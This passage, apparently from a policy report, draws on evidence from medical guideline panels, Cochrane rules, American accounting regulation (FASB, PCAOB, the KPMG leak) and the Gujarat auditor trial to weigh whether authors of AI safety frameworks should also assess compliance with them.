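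*Analysis of decisions made in meta-analyses of depression screening* (Goodyear-Smith, van Driel and colleagues, 2012) examined five systematic reviews of whether doctors should screen patients for depression. Two groups had written the reviews, and over eight years they repeatedly reached opposite conclusions. Systematic reviews use explicit methods meant to prevent this, but reviewers still choose which studies to include and which results to combine.

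None of this directly measures blind spots. Bastian (2019), in *Should we trust meta-analyses with meta conflicts of interest?*, doubts that the people responsible for a body of research are the most likely to notice what their whole field has missed or keeps getting wrong. Research on breast cancer screening offers some support. One harm of screening is overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have troubled the patient. Jørgensen, Klahn and Gøtzsche (2007) examined 143 articles and found that 40% of those by authors who worked in screening downplayed or rejected overdiagnosis, compared with 7% of those by authors with no connection to screening. But Gøtzsche was a prominent critic of screening, so the people classifying the articles also had a stake.

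### How guideline panels and Cochrane handle authors

Clinical guidelines recommend treatments, and the experts who write them have often published the studies they must assess. Relias Media's *Conflicts of Interest Are Prevalent in Clinical Guidelines* quotes Henry Brems, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, who argues that intellectual conflicts could be as big a problem as financial ones but are harder to define.

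For the ninth edition of its guidelines on preventing blood clots, the American College of Chest Physicians had panel members declare their conflicts of interest for each recommendation and class them as primary or secondary. A member with a primary conflict, whether financial or intellectual, had a restricted role in deciding that recommendation but could still work on the others.

Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues, in *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, counted the panel members affected by the intellectual part of the rule. Of 102 members, 37 had a primary intellectual conflict on at least one recommendation where they had no primary financial one. A policy covering only financial conflicts would have missed these cases. They affected only 63 of the 431 recommendations, so restricting the 37 members item by item left most recommendations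 untouched, whereas barring them entirely would have removed more than a third of the panel.

Cochrane's rules are more specific about tasks. Under the policy that Macbeth, Webster and colleagues (2020) prepared, *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content*, anyone who helped to conduct, analyse or publish a study that a review might include must declare it. That person may not:

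- set the review's overall criteria for including and excluding studies
- decide whether their own study qualifies
- extract data from it
- assess its risk of bias
- rate the certainty of its evidence

The person can still be an author of the review, and can lead it unless a company controlled the study. Declarations cover the 36 months before the review was registered. Cochrane reworded the policy in 2025 without changing the rules.

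The first prohibition is the most useful against blind spots. An author with a stake in one study could shape the result without handling that study, by writing criteria that exclude the studies that contradict it. Most of the independence rules proposed for AI assessors cover who makes the final judgement but not who chose the questions.

Cochrane treats other intellectual interests much more lightly. It requires people to declare published opinions and membership of groups with a relevant ideological position, but these never bar anyone from taking part. When Cochrane compared other organisations' policies before the revision, it noted that there was no clear empirical evidence on the effects of non-financial interests, and suggested handling them differently from financial ones.

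Researchers have published little on whether excluding authors improves the conclusions. Akl and colleagues counted conflicts but did not test whether the recommendations changed. The nearest evidence is a study by Norris and colleagues (2012) of 12 mammography guidelines. Guidelines were more likely to recommend routine screening if the lead author had published more on breast disease, and more likely to advise against it if the panel had a higher share of primary care doctors. So changing who sits on a panel may well change its advice, but neither group is obviously neutral. Twelve guidelines are too few for a precise estimate.

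The loss of expertise is even harder to quantify. A Cochrane editorial, *Cochrane's plans to update its COI policy*, warns that a team of specialists who have all published on a treatment deserves some scepticism, but that a team with no specialists may miss important clinical implications. It adds that Cochrane's 2014 limits on conflicted authors were a compromise with people who thought stricter rules would make it too hard to attract good researchers in some fields. *Triangulating meta-analyses*, which discusses research into a gene and depression, recommends leaving meta-analyses to people who have published no studies on the subject, though it concedes that this may be difficult in practice. It would also exclude known sceptics, since they too have a position to defend. As an alternative, it suggests adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on the method in advance and interpret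 the results together.

### Rules, companies and the direction of bias

A few AI cases closely resemble these studies. SaferAI scored a safety framework it had co-written for G42, much as overview authors graded their own reviews. Under the European Code, an evaluator can count as competent for having designed a test. When that evaluator decides whether the test still works, they are in the same position as the designer of a violence-risk tool. In both cases, the medical evidence is a reason to expect somewhat generous marks.

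METR's reviews of Anthropic are different, because Anthropic wrote the reports and METR's stake is in the idea of responsible scaling policies. Such a stake could make an assessor lenient or severe towards a company, and none of the studies in medicine and psychology indicates which is more likely. But they suggest that the assessor would be slow to conclude that the rule itself is badly designed, which matters most in an adequacy review.

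The effect may also differ in size for AI norms. Designers of violence-risk tools can earn money from manuals, training courses and expert testimony, so the gap that Singh and colleagues found may come partly from financial interest. An assessor that helped write a norm without pay and takes no money from developers might have a smaller bias. However, researchers can check a violence-risk tool against later arrests and convictions, while the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a generous judgement about a framework could go uncorrected for years.

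The effect may be larger for AI norms because their wording is often loose. Pieper and colleagues found the larger gap on the scale based on an overall impression, and many AI norms require a similar kind of judgement. More precise criteria would leave less room for an author's preferences, as would a check by someone outside the team that the assessors followed their stated method.

Restricting people item by item would be harder in AI than it was for the chest physicians, who had 104 panel members and typically nobody with a primary conflict on a given recommendation. An embedded team of six may have no one to take over if the person who knows a clause best also helped to write it. Cochrane's approach would still work for a small team if at least one other member could choose the criteria and make the judgement.

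If designers get better results only because they apply their tools more carefully, their figures are honest but still overstate how well the tools work for everyone else. Similarly, an AI safety framework might work well while its authors assess companies against it, and less well once accounting firms take over under a law like the one in Illinois. Reviews by the authors alone would not reveal this, even if they were completely unbiased.

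## Accounting and environmental auditing: what changed when the roles were separated

Medical guideline panels mostly let authors take part but limit what they may decide. American accounting went further and moved rule-writing to separate organisations, first in 1973 and again in 2002. Its history gives some idea of what separation can achieve. A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, tested a different reform, which changed who chose and paid environmental auditors.

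### How American accountants stopped writing the rules

Accounting standards govern how a company reports its finances, such as when it may count a sale as income. Audit standards govern how an auditor checks that report, such as how much evidence to collect. An AI safety framework or code of practice is more like an accounting standard because it binds the company, while AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is more like an audit standard.

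Until 1973 the Accounting Principles Board, a committee of the American accountants' institute, wrote the accounting standards. Most members served part-time and kept their jobs at accounting firms, so a partner could help write a rule and then audit a client's compliance with it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), whose members work full-time and must leave their firms, replaced it. Basu notes in *The Social Value of FASB* that the board has lasted about half a century.

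The accountants kept some influence over the new board. Their institute and several other organisations elected the trustees who appointed FASB's members, and the largest audit firms have commented on most of its proposals. The profession also continued to write its own audit standards for almost three more decades.

The 1973 reform did not prevent Enron's collapse. Arthur Andersen had audited Enron against accounting standards written by FASB rather than by a committee of auditors, but the reform had done nothing about Andersen's consulting work or the fees it earned from Enron.

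Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation. The PCAOB sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and their work, and takes enforcement action, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members* (2026). It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the board's members and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*.

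Sarbanes-Oxley stopped audit firms from writing the standards for their own work on listed companies, but it gave the PCAOB the job of both writing those standards and judging whether firms meet them. This conflicts with Kalkar and colleagues' principle that rule-setters should not apply the rules. The PCAOB does not sell audits, so it has no commercial reason to make the standards easy, but it could be slow to recognise that a standard it wrote is bad.

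The PCAOB recently revised one of its own standards, but this doesn't necessarily show that people can change their minds about rules they wrote. In 2024 the board adopted a standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 it proposed to rescind parts of the standard, including a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls. The board adopted amendments in September, but by then the SEC had replaced most of its members, so the people who revised the standard were largely not the people who had approved it.

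The PCAOB still needs the profession's knowledge. In March 2026 it announced a fellowship to bring in auditors with recent practical experience (PCAOB, 2026). The PCAOB's *Audit Practitioner Fellowship* describes the fellows as full-time employees who spend two years on standard-setting, research and guidance. The board named the first two in September. This resembles the FASB model, in which practitioners contribute their expertise after leaving their firms. If the fellows later return to auditing, they will apply standards they helped write, which will restore some of the original overlap.

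### The PCAOB in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and required a substantial reduction in staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, recounts these events in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

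The board's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). The 2026 budget also cut the chair's salary by 52% and the other members' salaries by 42%. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, and promises in its five-year strategy to overhaul inspections (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

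Political control of the PCAOB has grown since the Supreme Court held that the SEC can remove its board members at will. A commentator in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* says it then became customary to replace the board when control of the SEC changes hands. He finds it harder to see the members as purely technical experts, and says this model differs from the one Congress had in mind.

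Ties to the profession have also returned among senior regulators. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the four biggest accounting firms. Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’* notes that the SEC's chief accountant and the chair of FASB also used to work for EY. All three have left the firm, as the rules require, but they built their careers there.

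Kramer is concerned about a sudden improvement in inspection results. The PCAOB records a serious deficiency when an auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. It found such deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits it inspected in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell furthest, from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. According to Kramer, the chance of random variation producing the overall drop from 2024 to 2025 is about 1 in 14,000.

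The audits may have become much better, or the inspections may have become more lenient. If inspectors found 20 deficient audits out of 100 one year, and the next year recorded only two-fifths of the deficiencies they would have recorded before, the rate would fall to 8% without any change in the audits. Firms may challenge a draft report, and the board can then remove findings, but this happens in private. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer thinks successful challenges are a plausible explanation.

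He admits this is speculation, and he has no evidence that former EY staff intervened on the firm's behalf. He wants the PCAOB and the SEC to confirm that such staff stayed out of any decisions about EY. He also complained in September that the PCAOB had not explained the improvement. The board has since published a staff update on the 2025 inspections, dated 22 October in PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026).

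The results of AI assessments could be hard to interpret in the same way. If a public body wrote the standard for AI audits and also inspected them, a rising pass rate could mean safer companies, better auditors or a weaker inspector. Outsiders would need to repeat some of the assessments to find out which.

### How standard setters' careers relate to their rules

People do not lose the outlook they acquired at a firm when they leave it. *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2013) examined whether the careers of FASB members and SEC commissioners were related to the rules they proposed. The study used 149 proposals from 1973 to 2007 and the biographies of all 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners who served in those years.

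They described each proposal by two qualities that FASB itself considers fundamental. Accounting information is reliable if people can depend on it, and relevant if it helps them make decisions. The two can conflict. A company may know exactly what it paid for a building 20 years ago, but an investor would rather know what the building is worth today, which somebody has to estimate. Accounting at current values is called fair-value accounting.

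To avoid relying on their own opinions, Allen and Ramanna used 908 comment letters in which the largest audit firms had responded to the proposals. They then compared the firms' views with the average background of the regulators in office at the time:

- When more FASB members had worked in investment banking or investment management, the audit firms tended to see the proposals as less reliable and more relevant. This was partly because these members tended to propose fair-value methods.
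- More SEC commissioners with the same background also went with less reliable proposals.
- A background in auditing had no detectable relationship with either quality.
- Longer average service went with less reliable proposals.
- More Democrats on FASB went with more reliable and less relevant proposals, but this pattern disappeared once Allen and Ramanna took careers in finance into account.

The finding about auditors is the most relevant to authorship overlap. Allen and Ramanna expected former auditors to favour reliable rules, which lower an auditor's risk of being sued, but did not find that they did. This is mild evidence that people can leave an assessing profession without writing rules to suit it. But the study covered only 39 FASB members, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured just two qualities of the rules, and a rule can help auditors in other ways,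 such as by creating more work for them.

The finding about finance is stronger, since it held when Allen and Ramanna removed each regulator in turn, and when two research assistants unaware of the study's purpose, rather than the audit firms, judged the proposals. It still does not establish that people from finance caused the change. The financial sector grew during these years and may have both pushed for fair-value rules and helped get its own people onto the board. Allen and Ramanna call the two possibilities ideology and capture, and acknowledge that they can't fully separate them.

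For AI, the study suggests that barring assessors from drafting would change the content of norms as well as the independence of assessments. People with other careers, such as developers' staff, academics or lawyers, would replace them as drafters and bring their own preferences. A former model tester might want informative estimates of risk that are difficult to verify, while a lawyer might want requirements that a court could enforce. Nobody has studied this for AI, but appointing drafters from several backgrounds would be a sensible precaution.

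A separate board also controls the terms people use to judge it. Critics accused FASB of making accounts less reliable, and some members replied that people had misunderstood the word "reliable". In 2010 FASB replaced "reliability" in its basic framework with "representational faithfulness". Allen and Ramanna think the criticism was probably part of the reason. The new term may well be clearer, but the change also made the old complaint harder to state in FASB's own language.

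### What inspections changed

Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of US-listed companies. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses this difference to compare foreign auditors open to inspection with those whose governments blocked it.

The auditors open to inspection warned more often than those who were not that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed less earnings management, which means using the discretion in accounting rules to make profits look better. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began. The improvement appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

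More warnings don't always mean better audits, since a nervous auditor could warn about healthy companies. Less earnings management is more reassuring because it concerns the accounts themselves. Countries that blocked inspections may also have differed in other ways that affected audits after the inspections began. The lack of an earlier difference makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

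The study gives good reason to think that inspection improves audits, but it doesn't test who should write the standards. Both groups had to follow the PCAOB's standards when auditing companies listed in the United States, but they differed in whether the PCAOB could inspect them. The inspections seem to have helped even though the PCAOB had also written the standards, so this form of overlap did not make them useless. An inspector with no part in writing the standards might have done better or worse.

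Most private AI assessors are like the shielded auditors. METR and Transluce publish a lot about their methods and conflicts of interest, but no outside body has the power to inspect their files and check whether the evidence supports their conclusions. Judging by the accounting evidence, giving an outside body that power may do more good than changing who drafts the rules.

### The KPMG leak

Separation from the profession also depends on keeping the inspector's staff independent. In 2013, PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they covered at KPMG, another of the four biggest firms. In 2015, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB supervisor.

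In *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, the SEC alleged that Sweet downloaded confidential inspection material while preparing to leave the PCAOB, then got more from Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector who later followed him to KPMG. It also alleged that a third employee, Jeffrey Wada, was seeking a job at KPMG when he told Holder which of the firm's audits the board planned to inspect. In an order against another KPMG executive, the SEC described a concerted effort within the firm's national office to use the information to improve KPMG's inspection results.

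KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), the firm had altered past audit work after receiving stolen PCAOB data, and many of its staff had also cheated on internal training exams.

The criminal convictions were later thrown out. A jury convicted Wada and a former KPMG partner, David Middendorf, in March 2019, and the court sentenced them to nine months and to a year and a day in prison, respectively. Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* explains that in 2022 an appeals court ruled in an unrelated case that advance information about a regulator's plans was not "property" under the fraud law. That ruling did not concern whether anyone had leaked the plans. In December 2023 the same court sent the case against Wada and Middendorf back so that the government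 could drop it, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that Holder's convictions were also thrown out, along with those of Sweet and two others who had pleaded guilty.

The case shows how the prospect of jobs in an industry can undermine an inspector that is formally separate from it. It had nothing to do with authorship, since knowing which audits the board would inspect was valuable whoever had written the standards. A cooling-off period would have weakened the motive, but it would not have stopped someone from copying files.

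AI assessments are vulnerable to the same kind of leak, since a tester who hopes to work for a developer could give it secret test questions. The KPMG case is encouraging in one respect, because its staff would have had little reason to want the inspection plans if inspections did not matter to the firm.

### The Gujarat trial

Companies still choose and pay their auditors, a central feature of auditing that Sarbanes-Oxley did not change. Three former SEC chairmen had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this history and reports a test of a more thorough reform. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

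Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Under safeguards already in the rules, auditors needed certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

These safeguards did not work well. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

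Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
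3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges did not compete for these audits. Duflo and colleagues call the repeat visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The payment formula started from the error in each pollutant reading:

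error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

A positive error means the auditor reported more pollution than the back-check found, and a negative one means less. The researchers averaged the errors across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

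Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. The table gives results for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, and for all pollutants together.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

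Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In response, plants reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator, made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement persisted when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the two systems. The same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so the results did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

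The trial can't show which part of the reform had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients. They also have non-randomized evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

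### What the trial can and can't support in AI

The Gujarat trial is better evidence than AI policy usually has, so people may cite it for more than it tested. The auditors did not write the pollution limits under either system, so the trial does not show how authorship affects an assessor or provide evidence for or against barring authors from assessing.

The evidence from accounting and environmental auditing supports taking the choice and payment of AI auditors away from developers, as the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would do. It is a much weaker guide to METR's reviews of Anthropic, because METR already refuses payment from AI companies.

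The misconduct in Gujarat also differed from the bias one would expect in authors. Auditors who report readings they never took know what they are doing, and financial incentives can get them to stop, whereas someone who helped design a framework may sincerely believe that it works. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. The trial shows that better incentives can overcome a good deal of such bias, but that bias comes from attachment to a client, which is different from attachment to an idea.

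Back-checks are the part of the reform most relevant to authorship because they can expose a lenient reading, whatever its cause. A second team could rerun some of an assessor's model tests or reread the survey answers behind a company's claim. Such a check could have caught the missing survey answer that METR overlooked in its March review of Anthropic.

Back-checks work best, however, for measurements, such as whether a chimney emits more than 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre. No instrument can confirm that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". Tentative evidence from medicine suggests that overall judgements of this kind are the most open to bias, so back-checks would be weakest where authorship may matter most. A second team with the same background might also agree with the first and miss the same problems.

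An independent public body can also have blind spots. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe how NIST, the American standards agency, regularly tested face-recognition systems for years without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups. It measured this in 2019, after an outside audit, Gender Shades, had exposed the problem in commercial systems. NIST found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST was separate from the companies that made the systems, but it had chosen what to measure. Letting outsiders propose new measurements would have helped more than moving the same test to another agency.

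### What separation costs

American accounting could separate the roles because it had a large profession to draw on. Gujarat also had enough auditors for random assignment, with 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. More firms wanted to join the new system than it had room for. Far fewer organisations can test AI for dangerous capabilities, and they are less interchangeable. Random assignment could send an organisation that specialises in testing for deception to assess a biological weapons risk.

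Money is another constraint. The new system in Gujarat paid auditors almost twice the old market price, because an honest audit cost more than a false one. The PCAOB's planned budget for 2027 is 35 times the American government's AI testing centre's annual funding of $10 million. An AI equivalent of the PCAOB would start with fewer firms to inspect, but it would have to pay enough to attract people whom developers want to hire.

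Recruiting full-time drafters could also take staff away from assessment. If three of METR's 25 technical staff (12%) joined a standards board, fewer people would be available in the short run to examine the next model. The loss might be worthwhile if the board's work helped many assessors.

Accounting also already had common rules that FASB could take over. Each AI developer still writes its own safety framework, so a FASB for AI would first have to persuade or compel companies to accept a shared one. It would also need to work quickly, because an AI norm can become outdated within months. Allen and Ramanna studied 149 FASB proposals from a 35-year period, or about four a year.

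These drawbacks are smallest for document checks. Ordinary auditors could take over that work now, freeing the few people who understand dangerous capabilities to test for them. Separating the roles in capability testing will be practical only when more people have that expertise.
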